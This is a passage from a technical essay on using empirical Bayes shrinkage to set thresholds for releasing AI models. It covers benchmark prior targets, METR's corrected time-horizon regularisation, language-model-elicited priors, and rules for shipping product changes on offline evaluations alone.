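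The value of a good prior does carry over, and we can measure it in the running example. Suppose releasing a model is worth its true score minus 70. A developer who knew every true score would gain an average of 0.119 points per model tested across the comparable group. Without that knowledge, the developer gains 0.025 points with the bar at 70% and 0.065 with the bar at 72.5%, which uses the prior. Using the prior therefore removes 43% of the regret (the shortfall from 0.119), although it reduces squared error by only 20%. If every mistake counts equally, it removes about 26% of the regret. Both regret reductions assume that the developer knows m and τ exactly.

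## What happens when the shrinkage target is poorly known

The running example assumes the developer already has a target, the 60% average of comparable models. A real developer has to decide which models are comparable, and the answer is rarely obvious for a new frontier model. The target could be the score of the model's predecessor, the average of the company's earlier models, the average of all recent models, or a point on a trend line. The developer could also predict the score from related benchmarks, or ask experts or a language model what to expect.

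### Five targets for GPT-5

These choices can disagree widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model with capability C should score

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. Their list of 17 notable models gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and its predecessor o3 a capability of 2.51. They also estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year. GPT-5 came out 16 weeks after o3, so the trend predicts 2.68.

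To turn these figures into percentages, suppose a benchmark has α = 2 and D = 2.2, which would make GPT-5's true score 71%. Before testing GPT-5, a developer could have chosen any of the targets below. The bars are based on a 70% threshold and a standard error of 3 points, with the two errors treated as equally bad.

| Target | Score on the invented benchmark | Spread of the group | Bar if the developer assumes a spread of 6 points | Bar with the group's own spread |
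|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, projected from o3 | 72.3% | – | 69.4% | – |
| Predecessor, o3 | 65.0% | – | 71.2% | – |
| Average of 7 models from earlier in 2025 | 56.6% | 8.0 points | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Average of 9 earlier OpenAI models | 45.3% | 15.8 points | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| Average of all 16 earlier models | 43.1% | 16.0 points | 76.7% | 70.9% |

With an assumed spread of 6 points, a score of 72% passes under the first two targets and fails under the other three. With each group's own spread, it passes under all five. The average of all 16 models is a very poor guess at GPT-5's score, but those models differ so much that the formula gives their average little weight. The serious mistake is to combine a broad group's average with a narrow group's spread.

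The trend comes closest here, but Ho and colleagues fitted it to data that included GPT-5, so this is not a fair test. The 95% interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, moves the projection by at most 1.5 points over 16 weeks. The variation of individual models around the trend line is a larger source of uncertainty.

### Why a frontier model is not a random draw

Efron explains that empirical Bayes methods typically assume the true values are independent draws from one hidden distribution. A new flagship model violates this assumption because its developer built it to beat the earlier ones. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. An average over the previous year's models therefore mostly reflects past frontier performance.

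The models also aren't independent, because one company's releases often share data and training methods. Nine OpenAI models therefore carry less information about the tenth than nine independent draws would.

A shrinkage target based on a trend line allows for progress, but it depends on the test behind the trend. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found that the trend in time horizons was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, but only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more had measured human times. The other 26 had estimated times.

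### Kelley's formula and the choice of group

Educational testers met this problem a century ago. According to *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, Truman Lee Kelley was among the first to point out its consequences for examinations, in books published between 1923 and 1947. His formula for a student's true score is

estimate = ρx + (1 − ρ)m

where m is the average of the student's group and ρ is the test's *reliability*, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between students. In the notation used here, ρ is the shrinkage weight w. The invented test has a reliability of 0.8.

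Wainer (2000) illustrates the difficulty using two groups with different averages and a student whose score lies halfway between them. The formula lowers the score if the student belongs to the lower group and raises it if the student belongs to the higher one. If the groups average 60 and 75, a score of 67.5 becomes 66.0 in the lower group or 69.0 in the higher group.

The estimates are right on average for each group, but two students from different groups get different results for identical answers. In the long dispute over fair selection, some argue that ignoring a valid predictor penalises members of the higher-scoring group. Others reply that people should be judged on their own performance, even if that makes the predictions less accurate. Both sides can accept the same formula and still disagree about whether to use it, so statistics can't settle the question.

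Developers may have a claim to fair treatment, even though their models do not. If a regulator used Kelley's formula to shrink scores toward each company's past average, a score of 72% would become 69.6% for a company whose earlier models averaged 60%, and 72.6% for one whose earlier models averaged 75%. Only the second would pass a 70% quality threshold. Developers also have an incentive to choose the group that suits them, which would be a strong group on a quality test and a weak one on a test for a dangerous capability. Choosing the group before anyone sees the score gives them less room to do this.

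Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, raises a more technical objection. Classical test theory assumes that each person's errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores. Brennan argues that Kelley's estimates, which assume a linear regression of true scores on observed ones, are inconsistent with some of these assumptions. In the running example, if the developer tested a model with a true score of 75% many times and shrank each result separately, the shrunk scores would still average 72%, which is 3 points too low. Shrunk scores are predictions for a model about which the developer knows only its group and one test result, so a developer should not store them as measurements.

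### How wrong the target can be before estimates get worse

Suppose the developer's target m differs by δ from the real average of the model's group, but the developer has the right spread. The error of the shrunk estimate is

w(x − θ) + (1 − w)(m − θ)

The first part is the test's random error, scaled down. The second is the pull toward the target. Squaring and averaging over the group gives

w²σ² + (1 − w)²(τ² + δ²) = wσ² + (1 − w)²δ²

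The raw score has an average squared error of σ², so shrinkage is better on average when (1 − w)²δ² is less than (1 − w)σ². Dividing by (1 − w)² leaves

δ² < σ²/(1 − w) = σ² + τ²

In the running example the right-hand side is 45, so shrinkage has a lower average squared error than the raw score as long as the target is off by less than 6.7 points. The raw score's average squared error is 9. With shrinkage, it is 7.6 when the target is off by 3 points and 11.2 when the target is off by 10.

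This is an average over the whole group. For one particular model, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error only if

|θ − m| < σ√((1 + w)/(1 − w))

This limit is 9 points in the example, which gives the range from 51% to 69% found earlier. A model with a true score of 70% is 10 points from the target, so shrinkage increases its squared error from 9 to 9.8, even if the 60% target is exactly the group's average. Models close to a threshold that few others reach are most likely to fall outside the limit.

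*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, which in the notation used here is (θ − m)² < σ² + 2τ². Shrinkage therefore improves the estimate for any model within √2 × τ (8.5 points) of the target, however long the test is. The 70% model is further away, so shrinkage improves its estimate only if σ² exceeds 28, which means a test of fewer than about 75 questions.

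### How wrong the target can be before decisions get worse

At equal costs, the bar is T + (σ²/τ²)(T − m), so a target m that is δ points too low raises the bar by (σ²/τ²)δ. In the example, each point of error in the target moves the bar by a quarter of a point.

Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, derived the same bar for online experiments at eBay, which test a change on some users before the company decides whether to launch it. They assumed that launching a change is worth its true effect, positive or negative. If true effects have mean μ and variance τ², and the measurement noise has variance σ², the best bar for the measured effect is −μσ²/τ², which is zero when the average effect is zero. Similarly, if the release threshold is a true score of 70% and comparable models average 70%, the best bar for the measured score is the unshrunk 70%,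 provided the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the true score's distance from the threshold.

Any error in the target can then only harm the decision, even when shrinkage improves the estimates. Suppose the real average is 70% and the developer believes it is 65%. Shrinkage lowers the average squared error from 9 to 8.2, but it also moves the bar to 71.3%, which increases regret by about 15%.

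The opposite can happen when the threshold is far from the group average. Leaving scores unshrunk gives the same bar as shrinking them toward the threshold itself. So when the real average is 60%, a developer who doesn't shrink is in effect using a target that is wrong by 10 points. A better guess than that usually improves the decision:

| Target used, when the real average is 60% | Bar | Average squared error | Value per model tested |
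|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 70.0% | 9.0 | 0.025 |
| 60% | 72.5% | 7.2 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 11.2 | 0.049 |
| 75% | 68.8% | 16.2 | −0.046 |

Value is the released model's true score minus 70, averaged over all the models tested, including those the developer does not release. With a target of 50%, the estimates are less accurate than the raw scores, but decisions based on them are worth about twice as much as decisions based on the raw scores. Any target between about 40% and 70% does at least as well as no shrinkage. A target of 75% does worse than releasing nothing, because it lowers the raw score needed for release when most models near that cutoff are inadequate. A developer can therefore tolerate a large error if the target is too low, but very little if it is too high.

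### The direction of the error

The average score of past models tends to be too low a target for a new model, because capabilities have been rising. A low target raises the observed score a model needs to reach the threshold, so adequate models are held back more often under a minimum-quality threshold, and dangerous models are cleared more often under a dangerous-capability threshold.

Suppose a new generation of models averages 70%, with the usual spread of 6 points, but the developer still uses the old average of 60%. The bar is then 72.5% instead of 70%. The table shows the mistakes in 1,000 models from the new generation:

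| Threshold and mistake | With the right target | With a target 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality: adequate models held | 74 | 167 |
| Minimum quality: inadequate models released | 74 | 22 |
| Dangerous capability: dangerous models cleared | 74 | 167 |
| Dangerous capability: safe models restricted | 74 | 22 |

At a 5% tolerance and a shrinkage target of 60%, the dangerous-capability bar is 67.0%. In the new generation, a model that scores 67.0% has a 19% chance of being dangerous, so the bar should have been 64.5%.

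An outdated target in a quality test mostly causes delays, which the developer can correct later by retesting the held models. In a test for a dangerous capability, an outdated target weakens protection just when capabilities are growing quickly, so a cautious developer could calculate the bar with and without the prior and use the lower one. In the running example, the developer would use 65.1% instead of 67.0%. If the 60% target was right after all, the lower bar would needlessly restrict 73 more models per 1,000.

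### Admitting uncertainty about the target

A developer who is unsure of the target can include that uncertainty in the prior. Suppose the developer's guess at the group average has a standard deviation of s. The model's true score differs from the group average with variance τ², and the group average differs from the guess with variance s². If these two differences are independent, their variances add, so τ² + s² replaces τ² in the formulas.

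With s = 10 points, the total variance is 136 and the shrinkage weight rises from 0.80 to 0.94. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the bar falls from 72.5% to 70.7%, so the model that scored 72% passes, with an estimate of 71.3%. For a dangerous capability with a 5% tolerance, the bar is 65.6%, close to the 65.1% we would get by ignoring the prior.

The wider prior gives up about half of the benefit when the target is right, in return for protection when it is wrong:

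| Error in the target | Raw score | Shrinkage with s = 0 | Shrinkage with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 5 points | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 points | 9.0 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| 15 points | 9.0 | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 points | 9.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

These are average squared errors. The break-even error in the target grows from 6.7 points to 15.7.

The developer can also reduce s by testing more models of the new generation, since an error in the target affects all of them in the same way. Scores from five other new models, each tested on 233 questions, would cut the uncertainty about the group average from 10 points to 2.9. Adding scores from fifty old models would not help, because the uncertainty is about how much the average has changed since the old generation.

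### Heavier tails

A normal prior gives almost no probability to a model being far from its group, so much of a surprising score counts as luck. A *heavy-tailed* prior makes such models rare but plausible. It shrinks scores near the target about as much as a normal prior does, but barely changes extreme scores.

Goldberg and Johndrow found that eBay's experiments from 2016 called for a heavy-tailed prior, because most measured effects were near zero but many more were large than a normal curve allows. They fitted a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, with a centre of −0.02%, a scale of 0.18 and 2.3 degrees of freedom, which makes the tails very heavy. For an experiment with the median standard error of 0.3, the best cutoff was a measured gain of 0.04%. This corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.45, far more lenient than the usual 0.05. They suggest that the 0.05 threshold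 may partly compensate for teams that revise a failed change and test it again.

With a normal prior, the cutoff moves in proportion to the prior's centre, without limit. When the centre of the heavy-tailed prior was varied, the cutoff moved less, and once the centre was far enough from zero, the cutoff moved back toward zero. This happens because a result far from the centre is then more likely to be a real exception than a random error. With the heavy-tailed prior, a badly wrong centre therefore does limited harm to the decision.

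Mudd and colleagues use the same idea in the hybrid shrinkage they tested on Meta's experiments. They assume an inverse-gamma distribution for each experiment's prior variance, which is equivalent to a Student t prior. To avoid slow numerical integration, they can fix each variance at its most probable value.

A mixture of two normal priors behaves similarly and is easy to calculate. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is ordinary, with the usual spread of 6 points around 60%, and a 20% chance that it comes from a much wider distribution with a spread of 20. The observed score updates these chances. At 66%, the probability that the model is ordinary rises to 89%. At 84%, it falls to 4%, and the estimate barely shrinks:

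| Observed score | Normal prior | Uncertain target, s = 10 | Mixture | Shrinkage capped at 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| 72% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| 78% | 74.4% | 76.9% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| 84% | 79.2% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 81.0% |

The mixture puts the 72% model almost exactly on the threshold, so heavy tails don't settle whether to deploy it. Once the test's noise is included, a score of 72% is only 1.8 standard deviations from the target, and an ordinary model could easily reach it. Heavy tails protect against a target that is obviously wrong, but much less against one that is off by 5 or 10 points.

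### Capping the shrinkage

The last column of the table uses limited translation, the cap described earlier with the baseball data. Efron and Morris proposed compromises of this kind in 1971 because the ordinary Bayes estimate has a large expected error when the true value is far from the prior mean. Their rules avoid that large error and still do well when the prior is right.

In the baseball data, limiting how far shrinkage could move an estimate to 0.68 standard errors raised Roberto Clemente's shrunk estimate from .290 to .351, close to his later average of .346. Efron and Morris calculate that this cap reduces the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where the raw average has an error of 1, while keeping 80% of shrinkage's reduction in total expected squared error.

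The cap made other estimates worse. Thurman Munson started the season at .178 and later hit .316. His estimate was .244 with full shrinkage and .218 with the cap. It had the largest error in the group under every method, and the cap increased that error from 1.08 to 1.49 standard errors. A cap helps when an extreme score reflects extreme ability, as Clemente's did, and hurts when it reflects bad luck.

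For a release decision, the cap also limits how far a bad target can move the bar. With a cap of 3 points, the equal-cost bar stays between 67% and 73% whatever target the developer chooses. A target of 50%, for example, puts the bar at 73%, compared with 75% under full shrinkage. A developer who distrusts the target more can use a cap of 1 point, which keeps the bar between 69% and 71%. The cap is easy to explain to an outside reviewer, which may matter more for a published policy than a small gain in accuracy.

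### Predicting the target from other information

A better target would reduce the need for such protection. One option is to give each model its own target, predicted from its results on other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the group of 16 models above, the typical prediction error would be about 8.6 points at 71% and 7.0 at 81%. These errors would replace τ.

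These percentages make the method look more accurate than it is, because Ho and colleagues calculated them on the same results they used to fit it. The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models like Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and the Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills.

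Specialisation is a particular problem when testing for dangerous capabilities. If a developer has trained a model heavily on software security, the model's general scores will predict too low a score on a hacking test. The developer would then shrink an accurate, worrying score toward a falsely reassuring prediction. The developer could add information about the training data to the prediction, but would need several earlier models with similar training to estimate its effect.

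### Asking a language model for the target

A developer with little data could ask a language model for an expected score and the uncertainty around it. Zou and Liu audited this practice for regression, which predicts an outcome such as a house price from several features. They gave the language model a description of the features and asked for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient, the effect of one feature on the outcome. They used these answers as the prior and updated it with a small dataset.

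The priors were compared with the best standard method on 18 external datasets, selected by a fixed rule, with 20 observations each. They clearly improved predictions on six datasets, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on four. The priors also helped with New York house sales recorded after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The improvement was 5.8% with 20 sales and had disappeared by 100 sales.

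The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and different companies' models. Suppose each answer about the running example's target is typically wrong by 5 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.95. The average of 20 answers is then typically wrong by 4.9 points. A developer who treated the answers as independent would expect an error of only 1.1 points and would shrink far too confidently.

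The models' uncertainty estimates were also unreliable, with 95% intervals that contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. In one test, Zou and Liu drew the true coefficients at random, so the guesses were bound to be poor. Estimating the prior's spread from the data cut the harm, measured against one standard prior, to about a quarter of what it had been. A developer with a single score can't estimate the spread this way, because a score 12 points above the target might mean that the target is wrong, the spread is wide, or the model is good.

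Zou and Liu also tested a gate that used the elicited prior only if it roughly agreed with the data. On some datasets the gate accepted harmful priors, and its error was up to 13.9% above that of the best available method. A mixture of the elicited prior and a weak one, weighted by how well each explained the data, stayed within 7.5% of the best method's error on every external test. These results favour mixing the priors over choosing one, but most of the experiments used a single small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and none involved benchmark scores. An elicited target would therefore be a reasonable starting point with a large s, but not a good reason to clear a model.

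### METR's shrinkage toward zero

In March 2026, METR corrected a case where the wrong shrinkage target had moved frontier estimates. To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that the fitting software also penalised large values of β². Such a penalty, known as *regularisation*, has the same effect as a normal prior on β centred on zero, so it shrank every slope toward zero. Zero is an implausible target because it would mean that task length has no effect on success, and METR describes the penalty as a mistake.

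An error in the slope changes the horizon estimated for the strongest models because they have few tasks near or beyond that length. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take a person two hours. The formula then gives a horizon h of 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours when β = 1. If shrinkage reduces β to 0.8, the same results give a horizon of 11.3 hours, because a flatter curve falls from 80% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths.

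Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The penalty had made the newest models look more capable than the data implied, so in a test for a dangerous capability, the error would have been on the side of caution. This was luck, because the same penalty lowered the horizons of weak models and generally lowered the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

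METR then tried shrinking the slopes toward their average instead of toward zero. It tested this by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The predictions kept improving as the shrinkage grew stronger, and a single slope shared by all models did best. So shrinkage, which had done harm in the same curve with a target of zero, became useful with a sensible target. With a shared slope, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

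This difference is larger than the effect of the original mistake, but both horizons lie within METR's confidence interval for the model. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. It also suspects that many of its longest tasks really take people less time than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Its rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% under the standard curve, but METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

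### Checking the decision against a range of targets

Instead of settling on a target, the developer can often calculate which targets would change the decision and check whether any of them is plausible. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a score of 72% passes the quality test if comparable models average at least 62%. Two well-informed people could disagree about whether the average is that high, so the developer should report the result as undecided.

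With a 5% tolerance, the same model would pass only if comparable models averaged at least 84%. On a dangerous-capability test, it would be cleared only if they averaged 40% or less. A developer who is confident that the average lies between 50% and 75% can therefore hold or restrict the model without resolving the dispute. The decision is harder for a model that scores 66% on the dangerous-capability test, because the 5% rule clears it if comparable models average 60% but not if they average 65%.

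*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes software that turns an AI agent's past work on websites into reusable procedures. For each group of similar tasks, the software sets separate thresholds for creating, changing or retiring a procedure. Each threshold is a weighted average of the group's own threshold and the pooled one. The group's own threshold gets weight n/(n + n₀), where n is the number of past cases in the group and n₀ is a fixed constant. If no pooled threshold has a good enough safety record, the software takes no automatic action and sends the case for review. A developer could likewise send a model for further testing when the deployment decision depends on the shrinkage target.

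A longer test reduces the effect of a wrong target. If the target could be wrong by 10 points either way, the bar could be wrong by 10σ²/τ², or 2.5 points on the invented test. Keeping that error within 1 point requires σ² to be 3.6 or less, which takes about 583 questions. That is two and a half times as many as in the original test, but for a developer with no good comparison group, it may cost less than finding one.

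## A release rule learned from past launches

A developer that releases many small changes to one product can use its own past launches as a comparison group. For each launch, it may know how much the change moved an evaluation score before release and how much it helped or harmed users afterward. If changes in the score predict the effects on users well enough, the developer can release some changes based on the evaluation alone.

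*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives a rule for deciding whether to ship or kill a change without an *A/B test*, or to run one. An A/B test randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. The paper compares the rule with the usual practice of running an A/B test. Its main example is an AI customer-support agent. The evaluation measures how often the agent answers test tickets correctly, and the outcome is the share of real tickets resolved without a human taking over or the customer returning within seven days. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from launches at Spotify, where Schultzberg works.

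### What a launch log has to contain

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a log for conversational AI. Each entry pairs a change's effect on the evaluation score with its effect in an A/B test, and gives a standard error for each. The log fixes every prediction before users see the change, so nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the result.

Developers usually defend an evaluation with weaker evidence, such as its agreement with human graders on individual answers, which doesn't show that raising the score helps users. Medical researchers face the same problem with biomarkers. Patients with better biomarker readings can live longer even if drugs that improve the biomarker do not prolong life. Researchers therefore check across many trials whether a treatment's effect on the biomarker predicts its effect on survival, a property called *trial-level surrogacy*. Schultzberg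 applies this check to evaluations by treating each launch as a trial.

An accurate evaluation can still be a poor predictor of how a model will perform with users. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people write different prompts for a new model, so a comparison on fixed prompts cannot by itself predict the result of an A/B test. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on systems that suggest films or products, lists the weak or missing correlation between offline and online results as an open problem. Measurement noise may partly explain the weak correlation.

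### Removing noise from the log

In the support-agent example, the changes' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on the evaluation score and 0.3 points on the online resolution rate. The true effects on the evaluation score explain 60% of the variance in the true effects on the resolution rate (a squared correlation of 0.6).

The log contains only noisy estimates, with standard errors of 1 point for the evaluation and 0.3 points for the A/B test. Noise raises the variance of the evaluation effects from 4 to 5 and the variance of the online effects from 0.09 to 0.18. The squared correlation in the log is therefore

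0.6 × (4/5) × (0.09/0.18) = 0.24

A team that relied on the raw log would think the evaluation less than half as informative as it is.

The correction subtracts the known noise variances, which leaves variances of 4 and 0.09. The covariance between the two effects, about 0.465, needs no correction if their errors are unrelated. That is plausible when the evaluation uses test tickets and the A/B test uses real customers. The corrected squared correlation is 0.465²/(4 × 0.09), or 0.6. Empirical Bayes makes the same subtraction to estimate the spread of true scores. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that enough experiments can reveal the true covariance even if each one is very noisy.

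With a few hundred launches, the corrected estimate is still imprecise. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 launches with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and noise variances equal to the real variances. On average, the raw estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected one 0.03 too high, but the corrected estimate was still typically off by 0.17. When the true squared correlation was 0.2 and the noise variances were twice the real ones, the correction increased the typical error from 0.17 to 0.24.

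The correction also goes wrong if a developer calculates the evaluation score and the user outcome from the same sessions, because their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.98, and 11.6% of shipped changes fail to help users, although the target is at most 10%.

Removing shared error can make a ranking of measures less accurate. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) used an archive of 262 experiments to rank 69 quick measures by how well they predict a slow business outcome. Measures that shared more error with the outcome also tended to track it better, so subtracting the shared error narrowed the gaps between good and bad measures while leaving most of the noise in the ranking. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. A developer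 choosing among several evaluations may therefore do better without the full correction. Schultzberg's rule still has to correct for the noise, because it requires the strength of one relationship rather than a ranking.

### Ship, test or kill

Suppose a new change raises the support agent's evaluation score by 3 points. The average change raises it by 0.5 points, so this one is 2.5 points above average, and part of that is probably luck. The shrinkage weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which happens to be the same as for the 233-question test, so the best estimate of the true gain is only 2 points above average. Each additional point of true gain goes with an increase of 0.465/4 = 0.116 points in the resolution rate. Since the average change raises that rate by 0.05 points, the predicted effect is

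0.05 + 0.116 × 0.8 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.28 points

Without shrinkage, the prediction would be 0.34. Schultzberg's formula does both steps at once by dividing the covariance by the noisy variance of 5 instead of the true variance of 4. As the evaluation gets noisier, the prediction moves toward the class average of 0.05. The formula already includes the shrinkage, so the developer should enter the raw evaluation gain.

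True online effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. With a prediction of 0.28, there is a 9.6% chance that the change fails to help users. If the developer accepts a 10% chance, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. Solving for the measured evaluation gain x gives

x ≥ 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05)/0.093 = 2.94 points

where 0.093 is 0.116 × 0.8. The developer ships a change that gains at least 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, a change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more has at most a 10% chance of helping, and the developer kills it. Every change in between goes to an A/B test.

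This rule ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to testing. Only 4.9% of the shipped changes fail to help, because most shipped changes score above the cutoff, where the risk is lower than at the cutoff itself.

The earlier cost rule changes slightly because the developer can also run an A/B test. If a harmful launch costs R and a test costs E and always gives the right answer, shipping is cheaper than testing when the chance of harm is below E/R. A 10% limit on that chance therefore makes sense if a test costs about a tenth as much as a harmful launch.

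A noisier evaluation needs a higher shipping cutoff. The thresholds for standard errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 points are Schultzberg's, and the other figures follow from the same formulas:

| Standard error of the evaluation gain | Ship above | Share of changes shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.16 points | 20% |
| 0.5 points | 2.36 points | 18% |
| 1 point | 2.94 points | 14% |
| 2 points | 5.18 points | 5% |
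| 4.2 points | 15 points | 0.1% |

The last row is for two separate scores, each from a test as long as the invented 233-question one. With that much noise, about one change in a thousand would ship under the rule. If success rates are near 60%, a standard error of 1 point requires roughly 4,800 independent tickets per version, though fewer may be enough if both versions answer the same tickets.

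Even if the evaluation were perfectly precise, the cutoff would be a gain of 2.16 points, because the evaluation explains only 60% of the variance in online effects. With a standard error of 1 point, the cutoff is 4.84 points if the squared correlation is 0.3 and 1.85 points if it is 0.9. Even at 0.9, the developer would still have to test 57% of changes.

### What a short log costs

These cutoffs assume that the developer knows the averages, variances and covariance exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from the log. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs of each of three lengths, set a cutoff from each log with a 5% target, and calculated the true share of shipped changes that failed to help:

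| Launches in the log | Average share that failed to help | Logs whose rule exceeded the 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

A developer has only one log, and although the averages are reassuring, the worst log led to a rate of 16.8%. Setting the cutoff too high only causes extra experiments, which is better than exposing users to harmful changes by setting it too low. A developer with a short log should therefore aim for a stricter target than it needs.

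The averages stay below 5% because many shipped changes score well above the cutoff. They move closer to 5% if teams keep revising a change until it passes, because shipped changes then cluster just above the cutoff. This is a form of the repeated testing described earlier.

### Headlines and support agents

The paper's only test on real data uses an archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy. In each experiment, the site showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg selected 183 independent headline changes and had a language model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get.

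Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have reduced the squared correlation only to about 68% of its true value. After correction for noise, the squared correlation was still only 0.023. With a 10% target, the shipping cutoff was a gain of 134 points. The largest possible gain is 100, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

The weak relationship is unsurprising, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding what the article is about. The test shows that the rule can detect an uninformative evaluation and block launches based on it. Because nothing shipped, the only evidence on how often shipped changes would fail to help comes from simulations.

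Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report a more encouraging case from the bank Nubank. They released ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The two variants that reduced evaluation failures the most, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, raised a customer-satisfaction score by 37 points over the original agent. A variant that barely improved on the evaluation had almost no effect on satisfaction.

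Ten variants are too few to set a reliable cutoff, and they are not independent changes because later variants built on earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues do not describe any correction for noise. They had also used the evaluation to exclude unpromising variants before release.

That kind of screening can make an evaluation look better than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true squared correlation is 0.6, and the developer has run A/B tests only on changes with above-average evaluation scores. The corrected estimate is 1, which would indicate a perfect relationship. Screening has narrowed the spread of measured effects so much that the full noise variance being subtracted is larger than the total variance in the data. A developer can allow for the screening only if it knows the old screening rule.

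Early user behaviour is a more direct predictor than an offline evaluation, but it also misses good changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined a rule at Netflix that predicts two-month results from two weeks of data. The rule detected about 65% of the improvements identified in the actual two-month results (its recall).

### Unlike changes in one log

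If a developer with few launches combines prompt edits, model replacements and other kinds of change in one log, the combined data can show a relationship that exists within none of them. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes of change. Within each class, the evaluation does not predict the outcome, but one class has higher averages on both measures. The combined data have a squared correlation of 0.81, which only reflects the difference between the classes.

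One simulation used two classes of changes, meant to resemble prompt edits and model replacements. The squared correlation was 0.72 in the first class, 0.02 in the second, and 0.27 for both combined. With a 5% target, a rule based on both classes shipped 9.8% of the changes in the second class, and 10.6% of those shipped changes failed to help. A rule based on the second class alone had a cutoff of 13.5 points and sent every change to an experiment.

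Choosing the right comparison group therefore matters even more here than for a shrinkage target, because a bad group also gives the wrong slope. Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before estimating the relationship and checking that the slope is similar across any finer divisions. But this check can't detect differences that the log doesn't record. When one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, the estimated correlation was nearly right for the whole mixture, yet 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a target of 10%.

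### A judge that treats the versions differently

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 95% of incorrect ones. If these rates hold for both versions of the product, the measured gain is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 times the true gain. A rule fitted to the judge's scores automatically accounts for this constant factor.

Now suppose the new version is truly correct on 65% of tickets, 2 points more than the old one, but the judge accepts only 87% of its correct answers, perhaps because it dislikes the style. The measured effect is

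0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points

The judge scores a real improvement as a small decline. The error is systematic, so scoring more tickets would not remove it. A bias in the other direction, such as a judge's tendency to give higher scores to its own model's writing, can make a useless change look good.

To find such a bias, the developer needs people to label a sample of answers from both versions, and can then estimate the judge's accuracy on each. If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, the measured effect of −0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

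### Audits after release

Once the developer uses the rule, changes that ship without an experiment no longer add outcomes to the log. If teams learn to raise the evaluation score in ways that don't help users, the largest apparent gains become the least trustworthy. But the developer measures online effects only for changes with smaller gains. Schultzberg proves that if the relationship changes only above the shipping cutoff, no statistical test on the remaining data can detect it.

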